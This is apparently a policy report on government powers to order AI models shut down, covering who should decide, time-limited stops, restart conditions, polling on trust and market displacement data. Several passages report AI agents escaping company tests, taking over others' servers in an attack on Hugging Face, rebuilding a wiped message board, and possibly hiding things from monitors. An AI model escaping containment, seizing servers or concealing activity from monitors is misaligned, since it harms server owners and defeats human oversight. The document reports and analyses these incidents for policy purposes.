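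### Who should decide

TechRound wrote in May that a shutdown power can become a political weapon if too few people hold it, but may be useless when needed if too many share it. The table compares six possible decision-makers. Its entries are rough judgements, and much would depend on how a law set up each decision-maker.

| Decision-maker | Likely speed | Technical expertise | Independence | Main source of pressure |
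|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet officer | Hours to days | Available through agencies | Low | The president |
| Independent regulator | Hours to days, with staff on call | High if well funded | Fairly high | The companies it supervises |
| Court | Days for a temporary ruling, months for a full one | Low, relies on both sides' evidence | High | Claims of national security |
| State government | Hours to days | Limited at present | Separate from Washington, but political | Large local employers, federal officials |
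| Expert panel | Hours to days, if on call | High | Depends on who appoints and pays it | Members' ties to developers |
| International body | Weeks or longer | Potentially high | High from any one country | Rivalry between powerful members |

A cabinet officer can act quickly and has access to intelligence, and voters can at least punish the president for a bad decision. The president can also dismiss the officer, so the president's attitude matters. Asked in an interview that Fox Business broadcast on 15 April whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, Trump answered "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Axios reported that Trump later sounded more relaxed, saying that people will "always have something to stop them".

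Trump's comments support the idea of a kill switch but don't settle who should control it, and he may not support a bill. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that before the midterms he threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Trump also took part personally in the action against Anthropic, so a company that had fallen out with him would have good reason to doubt that a cabinet member would treat it neutrally.

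An independent regulator would be better protected from the president, but it might still fail to act. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse. FINMA expressed concern for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. The paper therefore proposes that a supervisor record its decisions not to act, as well as its orders, so that someone could review both.

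In the paper, a supervisor's independence depends on who can dismiss it and who pays it. Developers would contribute to a common fund so that none paid its own inspector, and the supervisor's staff would have to wait before joining a company they had supervised. The paper acknowledges that the supervisor would still rely on developers for access and often for experienced recruits. Three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have some interest in the result, but the proposed rules would not require anyone to buy such a tool.

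Courts are the most independent of the six but the worst placed to issue the initial shutdown order. Judges can't test an AI system themselves, so they would have to choose between the government's experts and the company's. They are much better suited to reviewing an order after someone else has issued it.

A state government could act when the federal government refused to, as California proposes to do. But if a governor ordered a company to stop a system that the Pentagon wanted to keep running, the company would need a court to decide whom it must obey. A state that depends on AI companies for jobs and taxes might also hesitate to order a shutdown.

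Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, outlines something close to an expert panel for models that developers use internally. A government coordinator would receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to specialist groups on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would include government evaluators, outside experts and rotating technical staff from the developers. The developers' staff would step aside when a case involved their own company. Each group would agree on its emergency measures before a crisis.

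The proposal would start as a voluntary pilot, and the two agencies Mehta suggests, BIS and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot currently require companies to report. Having experts design the system doesn't remove politics. Mehta notes that American officials tightened the rules for designating financial firms as systemically important in 2023, then proposed in 2026 to reverse part of the change.

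An international body would be the slowest way to stop one model but might help governments agree on when a stop is justified. The Basel Committee, which brings together banking authorities from 28 jurisdictions, is a precedent. It sets common standards, and national supervisors apply them and make the decisions about individual banks. A similar committee for AI could define what evidence justifies an emergency order and leave each country to issue its own orders.

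Countries without leading developers may see little point in acting alone. In *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, Hale (2026) reported in September that the UK government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The full quotation from the headline refers to superintelligences in the United States, where a British order would have little force.

No single candidate is fast, expert and independent. It makes sense for different people to order a shutdown and to decide whether it continues, because the first decision depends most on speed and the second on independence.

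### A short stop that someone else must extend

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an emergency stop last only a short time and that only an independent body be able to extend it. The developer would have a right to a fast appeal. Whenever someone overrode a decision, the supervisor would publish that person's name and reasons.

The benefit is easiest to see in the cost of a mistake. A developer earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day. Suppose a wrongful order stopped all its sales. If the order lapsed after three days, the company would lose

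3 × $137 million ≈ $0.4 billion.

If it lasted for the 206 days that the D.C. Circuit took over the Pentagon's designation, the loss would be

206 × $137 million ≈ $28 billion.

Most orders would affect only part of a company's sales, and a court might suspend a bad one early. But the comparison suggests a time limit on orders could protect a company better than a right to sue.

Under H.R. 9917, the model stays offline if an official fails to answer. With a time limit, the model would go back into service unless somebody extended the order. That would be dangerous if investigators were still checking whether the model had hidden something from its monitors. The independent body should therefore be able to extend an order because an inquiry is unfinished, as long as it gives its reasons and sets a new date.

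The body that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe is not ready to decide whether a dangerous model should stay offline. Its five to seven members would serve fixed three-year terms, and no contributor could provide more than a fifth of its money. These are good protections, but its main task would be to judge whether companies had given adequate public answers about who controls their systems. It would not be a regulator, evaluate models or inspect weights. To rule on a shutdown, it would need technical staff and access to the evidence. Rosenbacke and colleagues also begin with voluntary publication and contracts, and they acknowledge that a contract would not bind an unwilling developer. A shutdown order would therefore eventually need a statute.

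Supporters of a strong federal power can object that even this process is too slow. A well-funded company could use every stage to delay, and a harmful system would keep running if an appeal suspended the order. This is a good reason for the first order to take effect immediately, but a weaker reason to keep it in force indefinitely, because the emergency becomes less of a justification as officials get more time to gather evidence.

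Critics can reply that three days is long enough to punish a company, and that an official could issue one short order after another. A law could prevent such repeated orders by forbidding a new order on the same facts. It could not undo the damage of the first outage, but having to publish reasons would make it riskier for an official to invent an emergency.

Some people doubt that officials need the power to order a shutdown. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates prefers compulsory monitoring and told NBC News that AI systems don't yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". The July attack on Hugging Face contradicts the first part of that claim, because OpenAI's agents took over other people's servers, but OpenAI could still stop them once it understood what was happening.

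The fastest emergencies will probably be over before any official can decide whether to order a shutdown. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a letter of 2 September in which OpenAI told 31 members of Congress that it was building fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe misalignment. Until those exist, the decision stays with staff working to the company's 30-minute limit, which is far less time than the government took in June.

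Rosenbacke and colleagues compare an automatic stop to the rule that halts trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too far. People choose the threshold in advance, so nobody has to choose it in a panic. Whoever sets it would still have to balance wrongful stops against missed ones.

If developers and automatic controls handle the first minutes, the government's power matters mainly when a company knows about a danger and refuses to act. A refusal usually means officials and the company have already talked, as they did in June. Officials then have time to write down the evidence and get a second official's agreement before the order, and an independent body can review the case within days. Speed and review therefore conflict less for government orders than for shutdown controls in general.

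### Conditions for switching a model back on

A shutdown order needs conditions for restarting the system as well as for stopping it, because a system restarted before anyone understands the fault may repeat it. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that during its own tests, OpenAI rebuilt a service that its agents had been misusing and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests resuming.

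The paper's rule for the next step in a model's development could also govern a restart. The developer would have to complete specified evaluations, resolve defined uncertainties or openly accept them, and review any serious incidents. A supervisor would check that it had done so. If an agent had escaped from its test environment, for example, the developer might have to find the escape route, close it, and let an outside team try to get out by the same route and similar ones.

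These conditions should match the reason for the order. A model could come back online once the particular danger has fallen to a stated level, with trusted users returning before the general public, as they did with Mythos 5. That is more realistic than requiring the developer to prove that no jailbreak could ever work, which no developer could do.

Officials can't write every condition for lifting a shutdown in advance, because they don't know what will go wrong. The law could still require them to state provisional conditions in the order, or within a few days of it, and to explain any they add later. Without that requirement, they can keep adding demands, and a company whose main product is offline would struggle to refuse.

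## Whether a government shutdown power lowers trust

The displacement argument starts from the claims that users know a government can have an AI system switched off and that they trust the system less as a result. Pollsters often asked Americans about AI in 2026, but mostly about whether they wanted more control over it. Much less is known about how a shutdown power affects people's trust in the systems they use.

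### Four kinds of trust

Someone who relies on an AI system may be trusting that:

- the system is safe
- it will stay available
- the company behind it is honest
- the government will use its powers fairly

A shutdown power can raise one kind of trust and lower another. A hospital manager might feel safer with an AI agent that somebody can stop, but be less willing to plan a night shift around it.

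The loss of availability could be small on average and still matter. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that an order takes a model offline for 18 days, roughly as long as Fable 5 was away. The expected loss is

0.02 × 18 days × 24 hours ≈ 8.6 hours a year.

A service that runs 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about as long. But most businesses can cope with short outages spread over a year, while 18 days without an essential system might ruin some of them, so a customer can reasonably worry more about a shutdown order than about ordinary faults.

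### How many people know

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, while Fable 5 was offline. Fifty-six per cent were not familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the model's safety. About half had heard of Claude. Among those who knew of any AI tool, only 9 per cent had used Claude in the past month, so losing Fable 5 could have directly affected few respondents.

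AI was also a low priority for voters at the time. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended nine days before the order. In it, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

Attention has probably grown since. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But following that news is different from knowing that officials can order a model offline, which none of these polls measured. The argument's first step, that people know about the power, therefore looks weak for most Americans. An order against ChatGPT could quickly change that,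 because it would affect far more people than the June order did, and they would all learn about the power at once.

### What Americans want from the government

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked the most direct question about a kill switch. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, just before the order, and 86 per cent agreed that "there should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems" (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

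Support was lower for some other measures. Morning Consult asked about using emergency laws to make AI companies comply with the government in *Americans Want Humans in Control of AI* (2026), a survey for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, on a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports a Politico poll on a pause alone.

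| Pollster | Date in 2026 and sample | Proposal | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June, 1,007 likely voters | A guaranteed "off switch" | 86% | 6% |
| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | Government safety testing, with arguments for and against | 59% | 23% |
| Verasight | 18–19 June, 1,690 adults | Federal power to block a system "found to pose a risk" | 81% | 19% |
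| Morning Consult | 25 February, 1,976 adults | Emergency laws to force companies' compliance | 35% | 45% |
| Data for Progress | September, over 1,300 likely voters | A pause and a ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
| Politico | September, US adults | A pause in developing more advanced models | 48% | 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | To 20 September, 1,277 adults | Slowing AI development | 55% | 13% |

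The wording partly explains the 86 per cent. The questionnaire lists the off-switch statement after two others about losing control of AI, and gives no argument against it. The institute acknowledges in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that the question did not specify a mechanism. The question also didn't specify who would control the switch. When the institute asked about government safety testing, it mentioned the criticism that it might give officials too much influence over private companies. Support was 27 points lower, even though testing is a much milder power than shutdown.

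Verasight's 81 per cent also warrants some caution, because respondents could not answer "unsure" and the question assumed that somebody had already found the system to be risky. In June, the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a system was risky.

Morning Consult asked its question during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, when the emergency laws would have made a company loosen its safeguards. People can oppose that and still support a power to stop a dangerous model without contradicting themselves. But a law that gives officials power over AI companies has to work whether those officials want to loosen safeguards or stop a dangerous model.

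Republicans and Democrats also disagreed about the emergency laws, which 54 per cent of Republicans supported and 57 per cent of Democrats opposed. They barely differed on the off switch, which 83 per cent of Republicans and 88 per cent of Democrats favoured. Americans seem to agree that somebody should be able to stop an AI system but disagree about whether the current administration should be able to compel a company.

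Few Americans trust the people who would hold the shutdown power. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in an Associated Press-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the same poll, 67 per cent disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. Voters trusted neither party to deal with the technology in an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters around the beginning of March, the Washington Times (2026) reported.

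AI companies are trusted no more than the government. Verasight found that 30 per cent trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge whether the model was safe, while 14 per cent trusted Anthropic more. In disputes about AI safety generally, 49 per cent wanted the government to have the final say and 15 per cent wanted the companies to. Asked about companies' proposals for regulation, 43 per cent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies and 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 76 per cent said businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI.

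A shutdown law would therefore move some decisions from companies that Americans distrust to a government that they distrust somewhat less. Ordinary American users are unlikely to lose much trust as a result, although a particular order could still anger many of them. People might trust an independent body more than either. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most on AI decisions, the most common choice was an independent scientific or ethics board, though only 22 per cent chose it. The military and AI companies got 14 per cent each.

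### Before and after the June order

The best evidence on how the June order affected American opinion is a survey that did not mention the order. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of interviews, the first in February and March and the second between 16 June and 19 July. Each round included about 1,300 adults, and 1,241 of them took part in both.

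The share of people who thought the government had done too much to regulate AI was 8.2 per cent before the order and 8.3 per cent after it, with a margin of error that allows for a change of about three points in either direction. The share who thought it had done too little rose from 65 to 68 per cent, which could also be chance. Even among heavy users of AI, who had the most reason to resent losing a model, the share who thought it had done too much rose only from 5 to 6 per cent.

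If the order had turned many Americans against government intervention, more of them would probably have complained of too much regulation. But some people may have thought the order unfair and still wanted stricter rules. Also, about half of the second-round interviews took place after Fable 5 had returned, when any anger might have faded. The survey is good evidence against a broad backlash, but weak evidence about trust in the models.

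### Wanting control and trusting AI

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act expect it to make people more willing to use AI. Most of the polls can't test this, because people may want controls on a technology they distrust and still distrust it once the controls are in place. After reports that AI systems had broken out of company tests, YouGov found in August that 61 per cent of the British public supported stricter government regulation of testing, while 24 per cent favoured self-regulation by the industry. This result, too, shows demand for rules, but not that the rules would increase trust in AI.

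The AI Policy Institute's questions about data centres are more relevant. Respondents preferred a ban on local data centres to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, by 57 to 21 per cent. When the data centres came with AI safety rules, respondents preferred them to a ban by 47 to 38 per cent. This suggests rules can make people more willing to accept AI. But the option with rules also included transparency requirements and help for displaced workers, and it did not mention a shutdown power. People may also accept a nearby data centre for reasons unrelated to trust in chatbots.

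An experiment could separate these effects. Verasight's June survey included one about a different proposal, to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. Verasight told a random half of respondents that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and the other half only that it came from a senator. Support was 64 per cent with Sanders's name and 69 per cent without it. Because the split was random, the two groups should have been alike in other respects.

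Researchers could test a kill switch's effect on trust in the same way. They would describe the same AI system to three random groups, telling one that the government could order it shut down, another that only the company could shut it down, and the third nothing about shutdown. They would then ask each group about all four kinds of trust. With about 1,600 people in each group, they would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference between any two groups. None of the polls described here varied the shutdown power, so they can't show whether it raises or lowers trust.

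### Foreign customers

Officials and researchers outside the United States learned of the power immediately, and many said they trusted American AI less. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said the order further illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, the area he speaks for. He said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". According to Semafor, European leaders were united in calling for their own frontier models, and Politico called the order a "wake-up call".

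Researchers who gave statements to the Science Media Center, a press service, mostly agreed about the warning but disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin said American models could disappear at any time, "sometimes for opaque reasons", and wanted Europe to build and run its own. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment, as with Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by the threat of trade measures.

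Röttger's remedy would leave Europe dependent on American models but give the American government more to lose by withdrawing them. Its advantage is that it does not require an industry that Europe lacks. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that the French company Mistral had fallen far behind, and that Europe was short of large data centres and power stations. But a contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the company had to obey the order, so a promise of continued access would have to come from the American government.

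Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign an agreement on AI supply chains. His main request was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models, but he came home without even an informal guarantee.

Reiners nevertheless thinks Europe's fears were overblown. He sees the order as a hasty response to the alleged jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had. If Washington wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it could do so without hurting its own most profitable companies. He is probably right that the order was not aimed at Europe, but it singled out foreigners by design, and European customers lost the model. Customers can doubt that the service will be available next month even if they don't think Washington is hostile.

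The order therefore damaged European trust in the availability of American models and in the fairness of the American government. The objections The Decoder reported did not concern Fable 5's safety. The evidence of lost trust is strong for officials, who complained publicly, and weaker for everyone else. The researchers were a small group of experts, and some work in a field that would benefit from the investment they recommend. None of this evidence measures how many European businesses came to trust American AI less.

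A law like the AI Kill Switch Act might worry foreign customers less than the June order did, because an order under it would require a dangerous incident and the law does not distinguish between users by nationality. But it would make the power permanent and give foreign customers no way to challenge an order.

### Programmers and business customers

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an informal study of Hacker News and Reddit, describes how anger over the June suspension among programmers who use AI models shifted from the government to Anthropic. Anger at the government peaked on 12 June, the day of the order, when many users sympathised with Anthropic, and then faded over two weeks. Distrust of Anthropic began to grow on 14 June and exceeded anger at the government by 2 July.

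One popular comment compared Anthropic to a company that advertises its doomsday device as the best on the market while warning that such devices need regulation. The comment questioned Anthropic's honesty and spread while Fable 5 was still offline. So a government order may damage trust in a company even when the company publicly objects to the order.

However, users also had other reasons to be annoyed when the suspension ended. Fable 5 returned with a weekly usage cap and an upcoming billing change as well as its new safeguard, and users called this a bait and switch. The cap and the billing change were commercial terms, so nobody can tell from the forums how much of July's distrust Anthropic would have faced without the order.

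The study also does not report how many posts it covered or how it measured anger and distrust, and it is inconsistent about when the ban began. People who post on these forums are not typical even of programmers. The study usefully describes what some well-informed users complained about, but its timeline is only suggestive.

Business customers have more reason to worry about availability. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that a switch could create uncertainty if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, thinks a mandate would at least set an emergency baseline for developers. He expects smaller companies to suffer most from a shutdown because they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models. Both are executives at companies that sell security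 products, and these are their predictions rather than measurements of what customers think.

### When a company withdraws its own model

Users can also lose trust when no government is involved. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it after users protested. In February 2026 it retired the model from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 public posts on X from 6,270 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026, and classified them with a language model.

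The most common theme was how OpenAI had handled the matter and whether users could trust it. It accounted for 15 per cent of the posts clear enough to classify, slightly more than users' experiences with GPT-4o. Only 2 per cent were mainly about alternatives. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46 per cent wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, and 42 per cent wanted continued access to the model. Fewer than 4 per cent asked for long-term preservation or a way to run it independently, such as published weights.

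These users seem to have cared about how the company made its decision nearly as much as about the decision itself. But people who post under a campaign hashtag are unusually attached to the model, and the data leave out users who didn't mind losing it or who left quietly. Wu has so far checked only the classifications of people's reasons for keeping the model, in a sample of 200 posts, and not those of themes or demands.

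The study can't show whether users would react more or less strongly to a government order. They might forgive a company that had no choice, or they might blame it as well as the government, as some programmers did in June. The study does suggest that part of the damage comes from poor explanations, which a law could address. Officials can't give two weeks' notice of an emergency shutdown, but they could publish their reasons soon afterwards. The draft AI Kill Switch Act would not require them to do so.

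## Whether users move to less controlled systems

After the June order, European officials said they trusted American AI less, and the Chinese developer Z.ai tried to use that distrust to sell its new GLM-5.2 model. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Z.ai promoted the model by saying frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". The argument that kill switches push users to less controlled systems depends on whether customers left American models because of the shutdown power, and on where they went.

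### Where a user can go

Someone who stops using Claude might move to another provider under the same law, a provider under another government, or a model they run on their own machines, which is the only one of the three without a remote switch.

A user who switches from Claude to ChatGPT moves to a system under nearly the same degree of control. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, OpenAI would need the same shutdown capability as Anthropic, and the same official could order its use. A smaller American supplier might fall below the bill's revenue threshold, in which case officials could not use the Act against it, but the supplier could still cut off its own users.

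Customers of DeepSeek's own service in China, or of Mistral in France, also depend on a provider that can stop the model, but a different government can order it to do so. An American agency worried about an agent running on a server in Shanghai would have to ask Chinese officials for help, and might not get it. But a French hospital might find a French supplier easier to hold to account than an American one.

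A company that runs a model on its own machines can turn it off, but nobody else can do so remotely. This may be safe enough if the company monitors the model well. It does not help if the person running the model is a criminal, because that person has the only off switch.

WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that many users of Chinese open-weight models pay hosting companies to run them, which keeps the users' data in the United States. Those hosts can still cut users off, so figures for the use of Chinese or open-weight models overstate how much AI has moved beyond anyone's remote control. But a customer whose host stops the model can take the same weights to another host or buy machines to run them, which a Claude customer can't do.

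### OpenRouter traffic around the suspension

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to more than 400 models and publishes daily counts of tokens, the small pieces of text in which providers measure use. *Quantitative Analysis*, the informal study that also tracked programmers' anger, used these counts to argue that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost during the suspension.

The table gives the study's weekly shares, with two columns calculated from its other figures. The third-week estimate for all GLM models assumes that 21 June, which the study does not list, was similar to the day before.

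| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic's share | GLM's share as published | All GLM models, estimated | Anthropic's tokens, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before Fable 5 | 19.1% | 0% | 1.8% | 4.6 |
| 9–15, release and order | 20.7% | 0% | 1.3% | 6.0 |
| 16–22, GLM-5.2 released | 17.7% | 4.7% | about 8% | 5.7 |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | about 7% | 5.6 |

The study puts Anthropic's loss of share at 3.1 percentage points, measured from its peak. But the release of Fable 5 had raised Anthropic's share that week, and some of that increase would be lost once the model was unavailable. Measured from the week before the release, the loss is 1.5 points. Anthropic's traffic grew by about a fifth during June, but its share fell because other developers' traffic grew faster.

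GLM's published share of 0 per cent seems to leave out the older GLM-5.1, which handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. That comes to 0.44 trillion a week, or 1.8 per cent of the study's total. The growth is still large when GLM-5.1 is included, but almost all of it came in the week Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The further rise from 4.7 to 6.7 per cent came mostly from GLM-5.1 users moving to GLM-5.2.

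The daily figures are the best test of whether the order itself sent people to GLM. Fable 5 went offline on the evening of 12 June. GLM handled 42 billion tokens on 13 June, 36 billion on 14 June and 50 billion on 15 June, all below its earlier average. The first two days were a weekend, but 15 June was a Monday. Traffic jumped to 262 billion tokens on 16 June, the day GLM-5.2 was announced according to the study, and to 600 billion the next day.

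If losing Fable 5 had been enough to make developers switch to GLM, some of the increase should have come before the new model's release on 16 June. Developers may have wanted to leave but had nothing good enough to move to until then, and the order and the release came too close together to rule this out. A new model that cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5 would probably have attracted many users even without the order.

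It is also unclear how many people were actively choosing a model. Most of the traffic on 16 and 17 June went to the old model, GLM-5.1, and that traffic collapsed within days. According to the study, software may have redirected requests automatically, or developers may have been trying both models by hand, but the study has no records that could show which.

Chinese models had been gaining on OpenRouter for months before the order. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that they had exceeded 30 per cent of traffic every week since 8 February, compared with an average of 11 per cent in 2025. An OpenRouter employee put the Chinese models' prices at 60 to 90 per cent below American ones. Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) found that proprietary models led open ones by 60 to 40 in March and open models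 led by the same margin in mid-June. The order came near the end of those three months, so it can't have caused a change of that size.

The trend also continued after Fable 5 returned. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-July, Chinese models handled a record 58 per cent of the tokens that American firms sent through OpenRouter. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) puts the share a year earlier at less than 10 per cent and describes cost as the simplest explanation. One startup, Lindy, cut its costs by 90 per cent when it moved from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek. If fear of another suspension were the main reason for the shift, the shift should have slowed once the government lifted the controls, although some companies might have needed a few weeks to act on that fear.

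### How far OpenRouter's figures can be trusted

OpenRouter's own total for the week ending 15 June was 47.1 trillion tokens, according to Hwang, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday. *Quantitative Analysis* gives 29 trillion for the same week. This may be partly because the study counts prompts but not answers. It also seems to leave out many developers, since the eight in its table account for almost 100 per cent of its total in the first two weeks. Anthropic's share of everything on OpenRouter was therefore probably well below 20 per cent. The study's figures are more reliable for the direction of the changes than for their size.

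The public data also have gaps. OpenRouter's *Data API* lists only the 50 most-used models each day and combines the rest. It leaves out private models and traffic from customers who do not let anyone retain their data. Those customers may be the businesses that care most about control. It also warns that developers divide text into tokens differently, so a Claude token and a GLM token represent slightly different amounts of text.

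OpenRouter's customers are also atypical. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimate that the service carries about 2 per cent of the world's AI tokens and probably overrepresents developers and sophisticated users. Seven in ten accounts use at least two providers, and the average account uses more than five models. Many customers can switch models by changing a line of code, so they would probably react to a suspension more than almost anyone else. The figures exclude direct purchases from AI companies, such as a bank buying Claude from Anthropic (OpenRouter, *AI Model Rankings*, 2026).

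If even OpenRouter's users barely switched models because of the order, less flexible customers probably switched less. But OpenRouter's figures don't count the people who began running models on their own machines, because their requests would no longer pass through it. The figures mostly measure switching between hosted models, all of which somebody can still turn off.

Displacement also matters more if it lasts. Borri and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of OpenRouter that found persistent groups of early users. If people who adopt a model early tend to keep using it, a short suspension could have a lasting effect by leading users to try a rival model. To test this, researchers would need to identify the accounts that used Fable 5 before 12 June and first tried GLM during the suspension, then check which models they used in the autumn.

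The later totals can't replace such a test. In the week beginning 2 November, Z.ai received 7.4 per cent of text requests on OpenRouter and Anthropic 5.8 per cent, according to a later edition of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*. These figures count requests instead of tokens, so they are not comparable with June's. Both companies had also released new models since June.

### What businesses paid for

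Token counts can mislead when one model costs many times as much as another. In June, DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million output tokens from V4 Pro, while Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50. A company could move most of its token use to DeepSeek and still spend most of its money with Anthropic.

Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) describes this pattern on another service that routes requests to many models. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11 per cent in April to 29 per cent in June, but they received less than 4 per cent of spending. Vercel attributes this to customers sending high-volume work to cheap models and keeping high-risk work on frontier ones. Anthropic received at least 72 per cent of spending in coding agents, back-office agents and app generation, where mistakes have serious consequences.

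Vercel (2026) reported that Anthropic's share of all spending on Vercel fell from 65 per cent in May to 61 per cent in June, then returned to 65 per cent by July, when Fable 5 was back. This pattern is consistent with the suspension having temporarily reduced sales. However, June's share was about the same as April's, when there was no suspension, so the dip could also be ordinary variation.

*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, a press report copied to the Link mailing list, says that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. This doesn't show that customers moved to less controlled systems, because customers who used the cheaper Opus 4.8 until Fable 5 returned would also have reduced Anthropic's revenue.

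The payments company Ramp has broader evidence on American businesses, because it can see which AI suppliers its customers pay. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4 per cent. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* put the share at 43.5 per cent in July, and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put it at 43.8 per cent in August. The suspension clearly did not lead many of these businesses to stop paying Anthropic.

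Ramp also tracks payments to services that give access to hundreds of models, including Chinese and open-weight ones. Among businesses that spent money on AI, the share using such a service rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 5.8 per cent in June and 6.4 per cent in August. The increase was gradual and began before the order. These services also sell access to closed models, so the share using open-weight ones is probably lower.

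In June, 93.2 per cent of the businesses using these services also paid Anthropic. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, compared with $10.59 for all businesses that bought AI. Ramp also found that first-time buyers were still choosing American developers. The typical customer of these services seems to be adding cheap models to what it already buys from Anthropic and OpenAI.

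Ramp's main measure would miss a partial move, because a company that shifted nine-tenths of its work from Claude to Qwen would still count as an Anthropic customer. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) describes a real case of a partial move at Thomson Reuters, which built its own model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen and is using it for document review that previously ran on Claude. The legal technology company Harvey, which had relied on closed American models, built a new model from Kimi K3.

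Both companies moved work to models that Anthropic and OpenAI can't switch off. Thomson Reuters' technology chief said the reasons were cost and how well a specialised model did the job, and neither company justified its model by the risk of a government order. If businesses are moving for such reasons, a kill switch law would cover a shrinking part of the market, but repealing it would not bring them back.

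### When a model disappears for other reasons

Developers regularly retire old models, so retirements provide a larger sample than a single suspension. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of 3,933 changes tied to models that had already shut down, 2,236 named the replacement. Only 8 per cent moved to a different provider. Between 68 and 74 per cent stayed with the same provider, and 16 per cent kept it and added a second.

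Kim found that the share that switched provider was 7 per cent whether or not the programmer reported that the application had broken. Early preparation does not explain this, because an estimated 82 per cent of the changes came after the shutdown date, even though Anthropic, for example, had given between 60 and 114 days' notice.

The results suggest that most programmers do whatever gets an application working again with the least effort, which usually means changing the model's name to that of its successor from the same company. If a shutdown order left the developer's other models running, as the June order did, programmers could switch to one of those about as easily.

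An order against every model from one developer would be different, because customers would have to go elsewhere. A retirement also gives users no reason to think a government might take away the replacement. Kim's sample is public code, much of it from small projects, whose authors may worry less about continuity than a bank or a ministry would. The 8 per cent is therefore a reasonable starting point for a narrow order, but probably too low for a broad or repeated one.

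The 16 per cent who added a provider may matter more in an emergency. Their backup makes little difference to safety while the main model is running, but if an order stops that model, they may all switch within minutes. Displacement could therefore be small in normal times but large during a shutdown, when officials are trying to contain a danger. This could defeat the order if the backup had the same dangerous ability.

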